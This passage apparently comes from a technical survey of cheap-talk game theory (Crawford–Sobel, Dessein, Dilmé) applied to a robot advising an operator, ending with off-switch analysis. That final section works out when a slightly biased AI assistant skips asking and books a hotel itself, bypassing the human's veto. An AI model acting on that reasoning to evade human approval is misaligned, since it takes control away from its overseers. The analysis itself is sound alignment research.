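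With a bias of 0.02, the first cell can be at most 0.08 long. In the four-cell equilibrium it is 0.13 long, and the operator responds with a speed of 0.065. The robot in the lowest state wants 0.02, so it would rather have her know its state and set the speed to 0. In the five-cell equilibrium the first cell is 0.04 long, and the operator responds with 0.02, exactly the speed the robot in the lowest state wants.

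At zero bias, the inequality becomes ℓ₁ ≤ 0, which rules out every equilibrium with a finite number of cells and leaves full revelation. Chen and colleagues assume an upward bias, so zero bias is slightly outside their setting, but the reasoning carries over. The selected outcome also approaches full revelation as the bias shrinks to zero, so NITS, unlike Farrell's test, gives a continuous selection.

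The lowest state is special because the robot usually wants the operator to think the shelf is stronger than it is, so few other robots would want to imitate a claim that the shelf can bear nothing. Chen and colleagues show that an equilibrium that fails NITS also fails Farrell's test, because a credible message of the form "the state is below x" exists. Farrell's test also rejects equilibria because of messages like "the state is above x", which is why it can reject every equilibrium. NITS doesn't depend on those messages, and at least one equilibrium always satisfies it.

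Hard evidence can have the same effect. If the robot could prove a tight upper limit on its shelf's strength, a robot with the weakest shelf could identify itself, and only equilibria satisfying NITS would survive. If it could instead prove a tight lower limit, a robot with the strongest shelf would do so, then one with the next strongest, and so on until every robot had revealed its shelf's strength.

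### Small costs of lying and ordered messages

Chen and colleagues also derive NITS by adding a small penalty for false reports, larger for bigger lies. In another version, there is a small probability that the sender is always honest and a small probability that the receiver believes every report. The equilibria that remain as the penalty or the probabilities shrink to zero satisfy NITS. Kartik reached a similar conclusion with a sales agent who files a formal forecast, which takes work to falsify, and can add informal remarks without effort. As long as falsifying the forecast takes some work, however little, babbling disappears unless it was the only equilibrium to begin with.

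These results also require that senders in higher states send higher messages. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the argument based on honest senders and trusting receivers can fail without this assumption. If it is dropped in a version with finitely many states, messages and actions, every equilibrium, including babbling, can be a limit.

Gordon and colleagues base the selection only on this ordering and the elimination of inferior strategies, and neither is enough alone. Both parties know that higher messages go with higher states and higher actions, and each discards any strategy that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. In their two-state example, the ordering rules out using "high" to mean low. Honesty is then never worse than sending the same message in both states, and it is better if the receiver listens.

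The continuous model takes many rounds. With a bias of 0.05 and three messages, the operator should never respond to the highest message with a speed below 0.5, because the robots that send it are at the top of the range. Knowing this, robots with shelves below 0.2 never send the highest message. That raises the lowest sensible response to it, and the bounds keep tightening until only the three-cell equilibrium remains, with speeds of 2/30, 9/30 and 22/30. The parties also reach this equilibrium if they keep adjusting to each other's last strategy.

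With zero bias and N messages, this kind of adjustment moves each boundary to the midpoint between two adjacent speeds and each speed to the middle of its cell, until all N cells are equal. Full revelation would take an unlimited number of messages.

### What a shared language can and cannot settle

All of these arguments add something to the original model. Farrell assumes that the receiver understands new messages literally, and Gordon and colleagues assume that both parties know the order of the messages. A cost of lying makes sense only if it is already settled which messages are lies. Even the evolutionary argument needs a population with enough time and variety to escape bad conventions. A skeptic can reply that the arguments explain good communication by assuming that the parties already communicate fairly well.

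Farrell and Rabin think this assumption is reasonable. They call babbling "absurd" when the players share a language and have no reason to lie. People start from the usual meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. The same reasoning applies to many machines. A robot that reports "0.50" in the units printed on the operator's controls doesn't have to invent a code, and a language model trained on human text starts with a large shared vocabulary.

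But the operator in Tong's example fully understands the robot's question and still doesn't infer from it that the shelf is probably broken. A common vocabulary would settle the meaning of "the bracket has collapsed", but not what a robot's decision to ask implies. It also matters whether each party knows what the other understands. *Fragile meaning* (2024), an experimental study, calls a lack of common knowledge about what is shared more insidious than having no shared language. Whether learning algorithms find informative equilibria without being given a language is a separate, empirical question.

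Garber and colleagues study only optimal policy pairs in off-switch games. Doing the same in the uniform–quadratic model at zero bias would mean starting from full revelation and ignoring the infinitely many other equilibria that perfect alignment allows.

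## 2000 to 2022: The best equilibrium approaches full revelation, and how fast the loss falls

Full revelation is a good approximation for a nearly aligned robot only if the best equilibrium at a small bias is close to full revelation. This is true in the uniform–quadratic model, because the length of the longest cell goes to zero as the bias does. That result doesn't establish whether the same is true for other payoffs and distributions, or how much the operator loses from a given small bias.

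Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that, under some extra assumptions, the receiver's expected payoff in the most informative equilibrium rises as the two parties' preferences become more similar. That alone doesn't show that the payoff approaches its maximum, because it could level off below it. Spector (2000), in *Pure communication between agents with close preferences*, proved that the most informative equilibrium converges to full information transmission as the preferences come to coincide. Agastya, Chakraborty and Bag (2015), in *Proximate preferences and almost full revelation in the Crawford–Sobel game*, established almost full revelation for the general 1982 model and described this result as completing Crawford and Sobel's analysis.

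### Why more cells are not enough

Suppose the robot put all shelves above 0.50 into one cell and divided the weaker ones into a million cells. The operator would know the strength of a weak shelf almost exactly, but the top cell alone would contribute 0.5³/12, or about 0.010, to her loss. Adding more cells at the bottom wouldn't reduce that. A proof of convergence therefore has to show both that a small bias allows many cells and that every cell becomes short as the bias shrinks.

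An equilibrium with any given number of cells, say 100, exists if the bias is small enough. Suppose the first cell, at the bottom of the range, is very short. The second cell only has to be long enough to make the robot indifferent at the boundary between them, so with a tiny bias it is also very short. If the bias is small enough, 100 cells built this way end well below 1. Gradually lengthening the first cell then moves the end of the hundredth cell up to exactly 1, which gives the equilibrium.

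If one cell kept a length of 0.2 however small the bias became, the operator's response to that cell would be well below its upper boundary. A robot at the boundary wants nearly the same speed as the operator would, so it can be indifferent between that response and the next cell's only if the next cell's is well above the boundary. The next cell must then be long too, and so must the one after it. Long cells would fill the whole range, leaving no room for 100 cells. This step relies on smooth payoffs, which make neighboring short cells nearly equal in length, so the lengths can't shrink to nothing along the way.

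### The loss with N cells

In the uniform–quadratic model, we can calculate the loss exactly. The state falls in a cell of length ℓ with probability ℓ, and the operator's average squared error within that cell is ℓ²/12. The cell therefore contributes ℓ³/12 to her loss.

The N cells have an average length of 1/N, and each is 4b longer than the one below it. We can write each length as 1/N + d, where the values of d are evenly spaced from −2b(N − 1) to 2b(N − 1). The cube of the length is

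1/N³ + 3d/N² + 3d²/N + d³.

When we add up the cells, the terms in d and d³ cancel, because every positive d has a matching negative one. The values of d² add up to 4b²N(N² − 1)/3. The cubes therefore add up to 1/N² + 4b²(N² − 1), and dividing by 12 gives

receiver loss = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The term 1/(12N²) is the loss the operator would have with N equal cells. The rest comes from the cells' unequal lengths, because lengthening one cell raises the loss by more than shortening another by the same amount lowers it. With a bias of 0.02 and five cells, the two parts are 0.00333 and 0.00320.

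For a small bias, N is close to 1/√(2b), so N² is close to 1/(2b). The loss from the limited number of cells and the loss from their unequal size are then each close to b/6, so the total is close to b/3.

| Bias | Number of cells | Longest cell | Receiver loss | b/3 | Typical error (square root of loss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 2 | 0.750 | 0.0365 | 0.0417 | 0.191 |
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.360 | 0.00653 | 0.00667 | 0.081 |
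| 0.005 | 10 | 0.190 | 0.00166 | 0.00167 | 0.041 |
| 0.0002 | 50 | 0.040 | 0.0000667 | 0.0000667 | 0.0082 |

The approximation is also good for biases between those in the table. Rearranging the formula gives

receiver loss = b(1 − b)/3 + (bN − 1/(2N))²/3.

In the most informative equilibrium, 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1 and 2bN(N + 1) is at least 1. These two conditions keep the expression in brackets between −b and b, so its square is at most b². The loss therefore lies between b(1 − b)/3 and b/3. At a bias of 0.01, the loss is between 0.00330 and 0.00333.

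The loss also doesn't jump when the number of cells changes. A new cell has zero length at the bias b where it first becomes possible, and the formula gives a loss of b/3 there whether or not the new cell is counted.

### Two different rates

The loss is proportional to b, so cutting the bias to a tenth cuts the loss to about a tenth. Because the loss is a squared error, the operator's typical error, measured in units of speed, is the square root of b/3, and the same cut reduces it only to about a third of its earlier value. From the top row of the table to the bottom, the bias falls by a factor of 625 and the typical error by a factor of 23.

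Cell lengths shrink at the same slow rate. The average cell is about √(2b) long and the longest about √(8b). Each cell is only 4b longer than the one before it, but there are roughly 1/√(2b) cells, so by the top of the range the increases add up to about 4b/√(2b) = √(8b).

As the bias shrinks, the error gets larger relative to it. The typical error is 1.5 times the bias when the bias is 0.125, and 41 times the bias when it is 0.0002. All of the operator's loss comes from the vagueness that the conflict creates, so letting the robot decide can be attractive when the bias is small.

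Which rate matters depends on how harm varies with the error. If harm grows with the square of the error, as the model assumes, the expected loss falls in proportion to the bias. But if the stack falls whenever the speed is more than 0.02 above what the shelf can bear, the operator can rule out a fall only if the longest cell is no more than 0.04 long, because she sets the speed at the midpoint of the reported cell. That requires a bias of about 0.0002, a hundredth of the error she can tolerate.

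### Whether a better conversation would help

Crawford and Sobel's sender gets only one message, so the linear rate might come from this limit on communication rather than from the conflict of interest. *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) considers richer procedures. In its version of negotiation, the two parties exchange messages for any finite number of rounds before the receiver acts. In mediation, a neutral third party hears the sender's report and recommends an action, which may be chosen partly at random, and the receiver can ignore the recommendation.

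They proved that no mediation rule can bring the receiver's loss below b(1 − b)/3. A mediator can reproduce the outcome of any negotiation, so extra rounds of talk can't get below this bound either. The loss with a single message is at most b/3, so a mediator or a longer conversation can reduce it by at most b²/3, which is no more than 1% of the loss when the bias is 0.01.

*Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) gives an example in which noise reduces the loss. With a bias of b = 0.1 and a reliable channel, the best equilibrium has two cells and a loss of 37/1200. If the channel instead replaces one message in 126, on average, with a random one, there is an equilibrium with three cells, which meet at 0.04 and 0.32, and the loss falls to 36/1200. That equals b(1 − b)/3, the lowest loss any mediator could achieve.

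The noise helps because it makes the operator set a higher speed after a low report. Robots in the lowest cell spread their reports over almost all the possible messages, so a garbled message looks like one of theirs. The operator allows for a possible error and sets a speed of 0.10, although the middle of that cell is only 0.02. That speed is closer to what those robots want, so they have less reason to exaggerate.

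Goltsman and colleagues also found that a mediation rule is optimal exactly when the sender in the lowest state gets its ideal action. The best equilibrium of ordinary cheap talk meets this condition when the bias is 1/(2N²) for some whole number N, as it is in every row of the table, so noise can't improve on it at these biases.

These results also give a way to test real advisers. *Truthful AI Advisors* treats a sender that distinguishes more than N(b) cells as revealing more than any equilibrium of the model with monotone reports. Similarly, if a receiver's loss is below b(1 − b)/3, either the sender is giving up some of its own payoff to be informative or the receiver committed herself to a rule in advance.

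### When the bias varies from state to state

A real robot's bias probably varies from shelf to shelf, and some shelf strengths are likely to be more common than others. Dilmé handles both by considering only small biases, where a single differential equation can replace the long list of boundary conditions.

Dilmé writes the bias in state θ as βb(θ), where β is its size and b(θ) is its shape. In an efficient equilibrium, the squared length of the cell containing θ, divided by β, approaches a function c(θ) as β goes to zero. Dilmé calls c(θ) the *coarseness of communication*, and a larger value means a vaguer report.

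For a uniform state, the equation follows from the rule for neighboring cells. If the lower cell has length ℓ and the upper cell length m, then m = ℓ + 4βb(θ), where θ is the boundary between them. The squared lengths differ by

m² − ℓ² = (m − ℓ)(m + ℓ) ≈ 4βb(θ) × 2ℓ = 8βb(θ)ℓ.

This change happens over a distance of about ℓ, so the squared length grows by 8βb(θ) per unit of state. Dividing by β gives

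c′(θ) = 8b(θ).

If the upward bias is constant, we can set b(θ) = 1, so β is the bias. Coarseness is zero in the lowest state, and c(θ) = 8θ. A cell near θ should then be about √(8βθ) long. With a bias of 0.02, this gives 0.283 at the middle of the range, and the actual cell there is 0.28 long.

The receiver's loss is approximately the average squared length of the cell containing the state, divided by 12. The squared length is about 8βθ, which averages 4β, so the loss is about β/3, as before.

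The differential equation determines only how coarseness changes, so adding a constant to c(θ) gives another solution. Dilmé shows that the efficient equilibrium corresponds to the smallest solution that is never negative, and calls the state where this solution reaches zero the *communicable state*. If the bias is always upward, the communicable state is 0.

Larger solutions describe equilibria with fewer cells. If the robot and the operator use half the largest possible number of cells, the exact formula gives a loss of about 0.71b instead of 0.33b, which still falls in proportion to the bias. If they keep using ten cells as the bias vanishes, the loss levels off at 1/1200. Dilmé proves that the longest cell in any sequence of equilibria shrinks no faster than √β.

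### When some states are more common

If most shelves are strong, the operator's best response to a report is slightly above the middle of the cell, because the stronger shelves in that cell are more likely. Let f(θ) be the probability density of the state and f′(θ) its slope. In a short cell of length ℓ, her response differs from the midpoint by about

(1/12) × (f′(θ)/f(θ)) × ℓ².

This may look negligible for a short cell. But ℓ² is proportional to β, so the shift is about as large as the robot's bias and shrinks at the same rate. Dilmé treats it as a bias of the receiver and subtracts it from the sender's bias:

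c′(θ) = 8[b(θ) − (1/12)(f′(θ)/f(θ))c(θ)].

When stronger shelves are more common, the operator's responses shift upward, in the direction the robot wants, so coarseness grows more slowly. Dilmé's examples include the density 2θ, a limiting case in which the chance of a given strength rises steadily from zero. With a constant upward bias, the equation gives c(θ) = 4.8θ instead of 8θ, and the loss is about 0.27β instead of 0.33β.

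With the opposite density, 2(1 − θ), weak shelves are more common and the operator's responses shift downward. Reports about every shelf above 0 are coarser than under a uniform distribution, but the average loss is again β/3 because the robot describes weak shelves most precisely and these are now the most common.

### Reducing the bias in only some states

Dilmé shows that making a robot better aligned in some situations, and no worse in others, can make its reports less precise.

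Suppose the robot prefers speeds near 0.60, so b(θ) = 0.60 − θ. It wants to go slightly too fast on weaker shelves and slightly too slowly on stronger ones. If β is 0.1, for example, a robot whose shelf can bear 0.10 wants a speed of 0.15, and one whose shelf can bear 0.90 wants 0.87.

Under the equation, cells get longer from the bottom of the range up to 0.60 and shorter after that, so reports are vaguest around 0.60, where the robot and the operator agree. Each cell's length depends on its neighbor's, so the vagueness that builds up among weak shelves carries over into states without conflict.

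If an engineer halves the robot's excess caution on shelves above 0.60, the cells below 0.60 stay the same length. Above 0.60, the cells shorten because the robot prefers lower speeds. With half that preference they shorten less, so reports about strong shelves become vaguer. The table gives the losses that the equation implies for this change and some others when states are uniformly distributed.

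| Change to the robot's bias | Approximate receiver loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.089β |
| Half as large above 0.60 | 0.092β |
| Almost eliminated above 0.60 | 0.096β |
| Almost eliminated below 0.60 | 0.046β |
| Half as large everywhere | 0.044β |

Here β keeps its original value in every row. Almost eliminating the bias on strong shelves increases the loss by about 8%, while doing the same on weak shelves nearly halves it. Reducing the bias on weak shelves also moves the communicable state from 0 to 1, so the robot reports most precisely on the strongest shelves.

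In Dilmé's example, a central bank reports on the economy to investors and wants to steer them toward a long-term target. A new central banker who is as concerned about low states as the last one, but more lenient about high states, can make communication worse for everyone.

This can't happen if the robot always wants to go faster than the operator does. In that case, reducing the bias in any set of states makes communication more precise or leaves it unchanged. The same is true if the robot exaggerates in both directions away from a point of agreement. Shrinking any bias by the same factor in every state also helps, because it reduces the loss by that factor.

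The problem therefore arises when a bias changes direction and a developer corrects only part of it. For example, fixing a model's bias only in the cases that are easiest to test could make its reports less informative, even though each correction brings its goals closer to the user's.

### Who should report and who should decide

The loss also depends on which party has the information. Suppose the robot's preferred speed exceeds the operator's by a small amount proportional to the shelf's strength, so b(θ) = θ. If the robot knows the shelf's strength and reports to the operator, who sets the speed, the loss is about β/9. If the operator knows the strength and the robot sets the speed, the sender's bias becomes −θ and the loss doubles to 2β/9.

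In both cases, the reports are most precise at the communicable state and become coarser away from it. When the robot reports, that state is 0, where the two parties agree, and the reports coarsen slowly at first. When the operator reports, it is 1, where the parties disagree most, and the reports coarsen quickly from the start.

Dilmé proves more generally that, for uniform states, if swapping the roles changes an increasing bias into a decreasing one, both parties do at least as well under the arrangement with the increasing bias. Dilmé applies this to two workers who differ in how burdensome they find effort, and concludes that the more efficient one should gather the information while the other sets their joint effort. For the same small disagreement between a human and a machine, the outcome can likewise depend on which one advises the other.

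### Payoffs that are not quadratic

Dilmé extends the analysis to other smooth payoff functions, as long as each party's payoff curves downward at its ideal action. The loss in an efficient equilibrium is still proportional to the bias, but the exact amount depends on how sharply the payoffs curve.

Many real decisions have lopsided payoffs. Going slightly too fast, for instance, may be worse for the operator than going slightly too slowly. She then responds to each report with a speed a little below the middle of the cell. If the robot's payoff treats errors in both directions equally, her lower speed acts as a further difference in goals. If the robot's payoff is lopsided in the same way as hers, the two effects cancel in the equation for coarseness.

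With smooth payoffs, any such lopsidedness matters less as the errors shrink, so it doesn't prevent convergence. If the payoffs have kinks, it can persist however small the errors are, and Dilmé (2023) shows that an arbitrarily small bias may then leave communication very coarse in every equilibrium.

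## 2002: Whether to take advice from a slightly biased expert or let the expert decide

The operator can avoid the vagueness of the robot's reports by letting the robot set the speed itself, which economists call *delegation*. The robot then chooses θ + b in every state, so her error is b and her loss is b². If she makes the decision herself after hearing the robot's advice, her loss is about b/3. At a bias of 0.01, she loses 0.0001 by delegating and 0.0033 by taking advice.

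Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, compared taking advice with delegating in the uniform–quadratic model, with an investor and a financial adviser in mind. He credited the general result to a 1999 draft by the economist Wouter Dessein. The published version, *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein 2002), showed that a decision-maker does better to delegate than to take advice as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty.

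### Why delegation does better

With N cells, the operator's loss from advice exceeds her loss from delegation by

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 4)/3.

This is positive for every N from 2 up, so delegation is better at every bias below 1/4, the range in which advice is informative. At larger biases, only babbling is possible, and her loss is 1/12. Delegation is still better until its own loss, b², reaches 1/12, at a bias of about 0.289. Between 0.25 and 0.289, she should let the robot decide even though it can't tell her anything she would believe.

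When b is below 1/4, letting the expert decide is still better than having a longer conversation or using a mediator. Goltsman and colleagues proved that the expected loss with either is at least b(1 − b)/3, which is more than the b² lost by letting the expert decide.

The operator's loss is the square of her average error plus the variance of her error. When she takes advice, she allows for the robot's bias, so her average error is zero and the whole loss is variance. When she delegates, the error is always b, so the variance is zero and the loss is b². Correcting the average error removes only b² from her loss, but it makes the robot's reports vague, which adds about b/3.

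If the bias is 0.02 and the shelf's strength is 0.65, delegation leads to a speed of 0.67 and advice leads to 0.82. Taking advice gives the smaller error only if the shelf's strength is within 0.02 of one of the five speeds she might choose, which happens one time in five. The robot also prefers delegation, because it then always gets its ideal speed.

Delegation works only if the operator can't take the decision back. If she could adjust the robot's speed afterwards, the two would be back to cheap talk. She gains from delegation because she gives up the ability to make small corrections.

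She can still set a speed limit in advance. Ottaviani cites 1977 work by the economist Bengt Holmström, who found that the best rule allows any speed up to 1 − b. Her loss is then b² − 4b³/3, slightly less than under full delegation.

### The tie at zero bias

At zero bias, the operator loses nothing by delegating, or by keeping the decision if she and the robot play the fully revealing equilibrium. Any small known bias makes delegation better. So a theorem that a human can keep control without loss when payoffs are identical doesn't imply that keeping control is best when payoffs are nearly identical.

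Both losses shrink smoothly to zero with the bias, so an operator who keeps the decision never gives up more than b/3. Only the best choice changes abruptly. Relative to delegating, though, keeping the decision looks worse as the robot becomes better aligned. The loss from keeping it is about 33 times the loss from delegating at a bias of 0.01 and 333 times at 0.001.

Taking the robot's advice and letting it decide can still be equally good under a small bias if the decision has only two options. Suppose the operator doesn't know θ and can only permit a grasp or stop it. A grasp is worth θ − 0.5 to her and b more than that to the robot, so the robot wants to proceed whenever θ is above 0.5 − b. If it recommends exactly that, she does best to follow its advice, because the shelves it calls safe have an average strength above 0.5 and the rest have an average below it. The outcome is the same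 as if the robot had decided, so her loss is b²/2 either way.

### Keeping a veto

In many real arrangements, the expert proposes one of a wide range of options and the decision-maker can only accept or veto it. If the operator vetoes the robot's proposed speed, a fixed fallback speed applies, and an off switch is the case where that speed is zero.

Dessein found that keeping a veto typically makes the decision-maker worse off than delegating fully, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. Mylovanov (2005), in *Veto-Based Delegation*, restates the exact conditions for a uniform state, a constant upward bias b and concave payoffs. With a fallback of p₀, full delegation is strictly better when b ≤ (1 − p₀)/3. For a fallback speed of 0.40, the threshold is a bias of 0.20. Above that threshold, the veto is better if the decision-maker is not too averse to risk.

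Dessein compared delegation with the most informative veto equilibrium then known. *Equilibrium Informativeness in Veto-Based Delegation* (Lubensky and Schmidbauer, 2016) shows how to construct every veto equilibrium and confirms that none is more informative than the one Dessein used. It also analyzes the case where the fallback is very low, as it is with an off switch.

If the bias is 0.02 and the shelf can bear a speed of 0.01, the robot would like to propose 0.03. If the operator could infer the shelf's strength from that proposal, she would switch the robot off, because a speed of zero misses by 0.01 and the proposal misses by 0.02. The robot therefore can't reveal exactly how weak a very weak shelf is. In the most informative equilibrium, robots whose shelves bear less than 0.02 all propose 0.02, and robots whose shelves bear between 0.02 and 0.04 all propose 0.06. Every other robot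 proposes its ideal speed. The operator accepts all these proposals, so she never uses the switch, but having it changes what the robots propose.

Her loss is b² + 2b³/3, or b² + 4b³/3 if the fallback is nearer the middle of the range. Both are slightly above the b² she loses under full delegation.

| Bias | Advice | Delegation with an off switch | Full delegation | Delegation with the best speed limit |
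|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0608 | 0.0453 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.1 | 0.0308 | 0.0107 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.02 | 0.00653 | 0.000405 | 0.000400 | 0.000389 |
| 0.01 | 0.00330 | 0.000101 | 0.000100 | 0.000099 |

She loses so little by keeping the off switch because she can't use it for fine adjustments. When the robot proposes 0.52, she knows that 0.50 would be better, but she can only choose between 0.52 and zero. The robot can therefore safely reveal what it knows about all but the weakest shelves. Most of the loss from keeping control comes from the freedom to choose any speed, so an operator who keeps only an off switch avoids nearly all of that loss.

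Small changes to the model can change whether the off switch or full delegation is better. The switch reduces her error on shelves weaker than b and increases it on shelves between b and 2b. She does better with the switch if shelves weaker than b are more than twice as common as those between b and 2b, and strengths are evenly spread within each group. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, found that a veto is better at any feasible level of conflict if it makes the agent drop bad proposals. Lubensky and Schmidbauer trace the disagreement with Dessein to assumptions about how likely the states are. In the warehouse, an off switch is most useful if many shelves are too weak for any grasp.

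The choice of equilibrium also matters. For a fallback in the middle of the range, Lubensky and Schmidbauer describe an equilibrium that is less informative but leaves the operator exactly as well off as full delegation. In it, she rejects any speed above 1 − b, as if she had set a speed limit. She must therefore impose the much lower fallback on a robot that asks for 0.99, even though that request would most naturally come from a robot with a very strong shelf.

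Mylovanov shows that a veto can achieve the same outcome as the best speed limit if the fallback is 1 − b. With a bias of 0.02, a robot whose proposal is rejected would proceed at 0.98. This fallback is close to full speed, the opposite of an off switch, and it approaches full speed as the bias shrinks.

### What the operator knows

So far, the operator has known only that all shelf strengths are equally likely. Suppose she can already narrow the strength to a range of width w. If she ignores the robot, her expected loss is then w²/12. Delegating gives a loss of b², so it is better only if w is more than about 3.5 times the bias b. With a bias of 0.02, she should decide for herself if her range is narrower than about 0.07.

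In the original off-switch game, the human knows the decisive fact exactly. At zero bias, it again makes no difference who decides, but here any bias gives the human a reason to keep the decision. Whether a small bias favors keeping the decision or delegating it therefore depends on who has the information.

### Changing what the robot knows or can say

An operator who wants to keep the decision can also limit what the robot learns. *Truthful AI Advisors* and the standard model take the sender's information as given. *Informational control and organizational design* instead lets the decision-maker limit the precision of the expert's information without seeing that information. Communication can then beat delegation to a fully informed expert.

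With a bias of 0.02, for example, the operator could give the robot a sensor that shows only which of 25 equal intervals contains the shelf's strength. The midpoints of neighboring intervals are 0.04 apart. If the robot reported the next interval up, it would raise the speed from 0.02 below its ideal to 0.02 above it, so it has nothing to gain by lying. Her loss is 0.04²/12, or about 0.00013, a third of what she would lose by delegating to a fully informed robot. The sensor itself has to be coarse, because rounding a fully informed robot's reports doesn't make it honest.

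Penalties for lying can have a similar effect. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, found that large enough penalties can make communication better than delegation, whatever the conflict of interest.

### When the direction of the bias is unknown

Delegation also loses its advantage if the operator doesn't know which way the robot is biased. Ottaviani supposes that the robot is equally likely to want to go b too fast or b too slow, and that only the robot knows which. The operator's loss from delegating is still b².

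But now she can take the robot's advice literally. With b = 0.02, a report of 0.50 comes from a robot whose shelf bears either 0.48 or 0.52, with equal probability. Her best response is 0.50, which is what the robot wants, so it has no reason to exaggerate. She never sets a speed below b or above 1 − b. Her loss is b² − 4b³/3, the same as with the best limits on delegation and lower than under full delegation, however small b is.

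The two possible biases average to zero, so the operator has nothing to correct. Ottaviani conjectured that delegation would still be better than taking advice in the limit if the bias were uncertain but centered on a positive value.

### A small chance of a large bias

The comparison also changes if 99 robots in 100 share the operator's goals and the other is badly misaligned, with a bias of 1, the width of the whole range, toward going faster than the shelf can bear. The average bias is still 0.01, as in the opening comparison, but the expected loss from delegation is now 0.01 × 1² = 0.01, a hundred times the loss with a known bias of 0.01.

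If the operator keeps the decision, there is an equilibrium in which the aligned robots report every strength up to about 0.909 exactly and give the same top report for anything stronger. The misaligned robot gives the top report whatever its shelf's strength. Nine out of ten top reports come from aligned robots, whose shelves have an average strength of about 0.955, and one comes from the misaligned robot, whose shelf averages 0.50. The overall average is 0.909, so she sets that speed when she gets the top report. An aligned robot with a stronger shelf can't get a higher speed from any other report, and one with a weaker shelf already gets its ideal speed.

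Her loss is about 0.0028, mostly from the misaligned robot. That is much less than what she would lose by delegating, and it doesn't grow if the misaligned robot becomes more extreme, because the robot still can't get a speed above 0.909.

| Probability of misalignment | Bias if misaligned | Average bias | Loss from delegation | Loss from advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0028 |
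| 1 in 100 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.0028 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 1 | At most 0.0833 |

In general, the expected loss from delegation is the average squared bias. Making misaligned robots rarer doesn't reduce this loss if their bias grows fast enough to offset it. If the operator keeps the decision, the expected loss is never more than 1/12, because the operator can always ignore the robot and set 0.50.

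A real robot arm has a top speed, which also limits the damage. If it can't go faster than 1, the misaligned robot in the first row always chooses 1, and the operator's loss from delegating is only about 0.0033. She could reduce this to 0.0028 by delegating with a speed limit of 0.909, which leads to the same speeds as taking advice. In this example, she needs to limit the robot's worst action but doesn't need to make each decision herself.

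## 2016 to 2018: The off-switch result and a robot with a slightly different goal

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot with exactly the human's goals never does worse by waiting for her decision in the original off-switch game, where she knows the value of the proposed action. A few lines of algebra show how biased the robot can be before this result fails.

### Why an uncertain robot waits

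In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which an AI assistant can book an expensive hotel for a traveler. The booking is worth U to her. She knows U, but the assistant knows only that it is equally likely to be any value between −40 and 60.

If the assistant books at once, the expected payoff is 10. If it does nothing, the payoff is 0. If it proposes the hotel and waits, she accepts 60% of the time, and the bookings she accepts are worth 30 on average. The expected payoff from waiting is therefore 0.6 × 30 = 18.

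The general proof compares the choices case by case. When U is positive, she lets the action go ahead, so waiting and acting give the same payoff. When U is negative, she blocks it, so waiting gives 0 and acting gives U. Therefore

gain from waiting over acting = P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0].

The same comparison with shutting down gives

gain from waiting over shutting down = P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0].

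Neither gain can be negative, and both are positive if the robot thinks the action might help but might also do harm. If it is sure the action can't do harm, waiting ties with acting, and if it is sure the action can't help, waiting ties with shutting down. For the hotel, the gains are 0.4 × 20 = 8 and 18.

The proof works because the human's choice depends on U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast the human with lightning, which might also switch the robot off. If interruptions were random, waiting would give the robot only a fraction of E[U], which is never more than it could get from the better of acting and shutting down.

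### Adding a small bias

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which proposes a way to make AI systems accept changes to their goals, objects that the off-switch result requires an AI that already tries to maximize the human's payoff, and that nobody knows how to guarantee this. A robot that does this only approximately may be easier to build.

Suppose the hotel pays the assistant a commission of b for a booking. The assistant's payoff from the booking is now U + b, but the traveler's is still U, so she still blocks it whenever U is negative. The bias here is an extra payoff whenever the action happens, instead of a shift in the ideal speed.

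Waiting and acting still give the same payoff whenever she would approve. When she would refuse, waiting gives the assistant 0 and acting gives it U + b. So

gain from waiting over acting = P(U ≤ 0) × (E[−U | U ≤ 0] − b).

The assistant waits as long as b is below E[−U | U ≤ 0], the average harm in the cases she would block. It still prefers waiting to shutting down, because the commission makes every approved booking more attractive.

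For this hotel, the threshold is 20. Neth also considers a more confident assistant, which thinks U lies between −10 and 90. Without a commission, it expects 40 from booking at once and 40.5 from waiting. The refused bookings would do an average harm of 5, so the threshold is 5. With a commission of 4, the assistant expects 44 from booking and 44.1 from waiting. With a commission of 6, it expects 46 from booking and 45.9 from waiting, so it books without asking.

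When the bias is below the threshold, the assistant waits, the traveler decides, and her payoff is the same as with no bias. In the uniform–quadratic model of cheap talk, by contrast, any positive bias lowers the receiver's expected payoff, by about b/3 when the bias b is small. The traveler avoids this loss because her information doesn't come from the assistant, which therefore has no report to distort.

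At the threshold, her expected payoff drops suddenly, from 40.5 to 40 for the confident assistant. But a small bias can cause only a small drop if the assistant's beliefs are accurate. The assistant bypasses her only when the average harm she would have prevented is at most b, so her expected loss is at most b × P(U ≤ 0). With a commission of 6, this bound is 0.6, and her actual loss is 0.5.

A robot can also be biased against an action. It then shuts itself down instead of asking if the bias exceeds E[U | U > 0], the average benefit of the actions the human would approve.

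### How confidence reduces the margin

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mostly analyze a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution. With mean μ and a standard deviation of 1, the threshold is

φ(μ)/Φ(−μ) − μ,

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ(−μ) is the probability that U is negative.

| Robot's estimate of U (mean) | Probability that the action is harmful | Threshold for b | Gain from waiting when b = 0 |
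|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.37 | 0.0085 |
| 4 | 0.00003 | 0.23 | 0.000007 |

As the mean rises, the gain from waiting falls faster than the threshold. The gain is the probability of harm multiplied by its average size, and both shrink, while the threshold depends only on the average size.

A robot can also become confident by learning more, which narrows its belief. If the mean stays at 1, the threshold falls from 0.53 at a standard deviation of 1 to 0.19 at 0.5 and 0.01 at 0.1. For a confident robot, the threshold is close to the variance divided by the mean. Any remaining chance of harm then comes from values of U just below zero, and even a slight bias outweighs such small harms.

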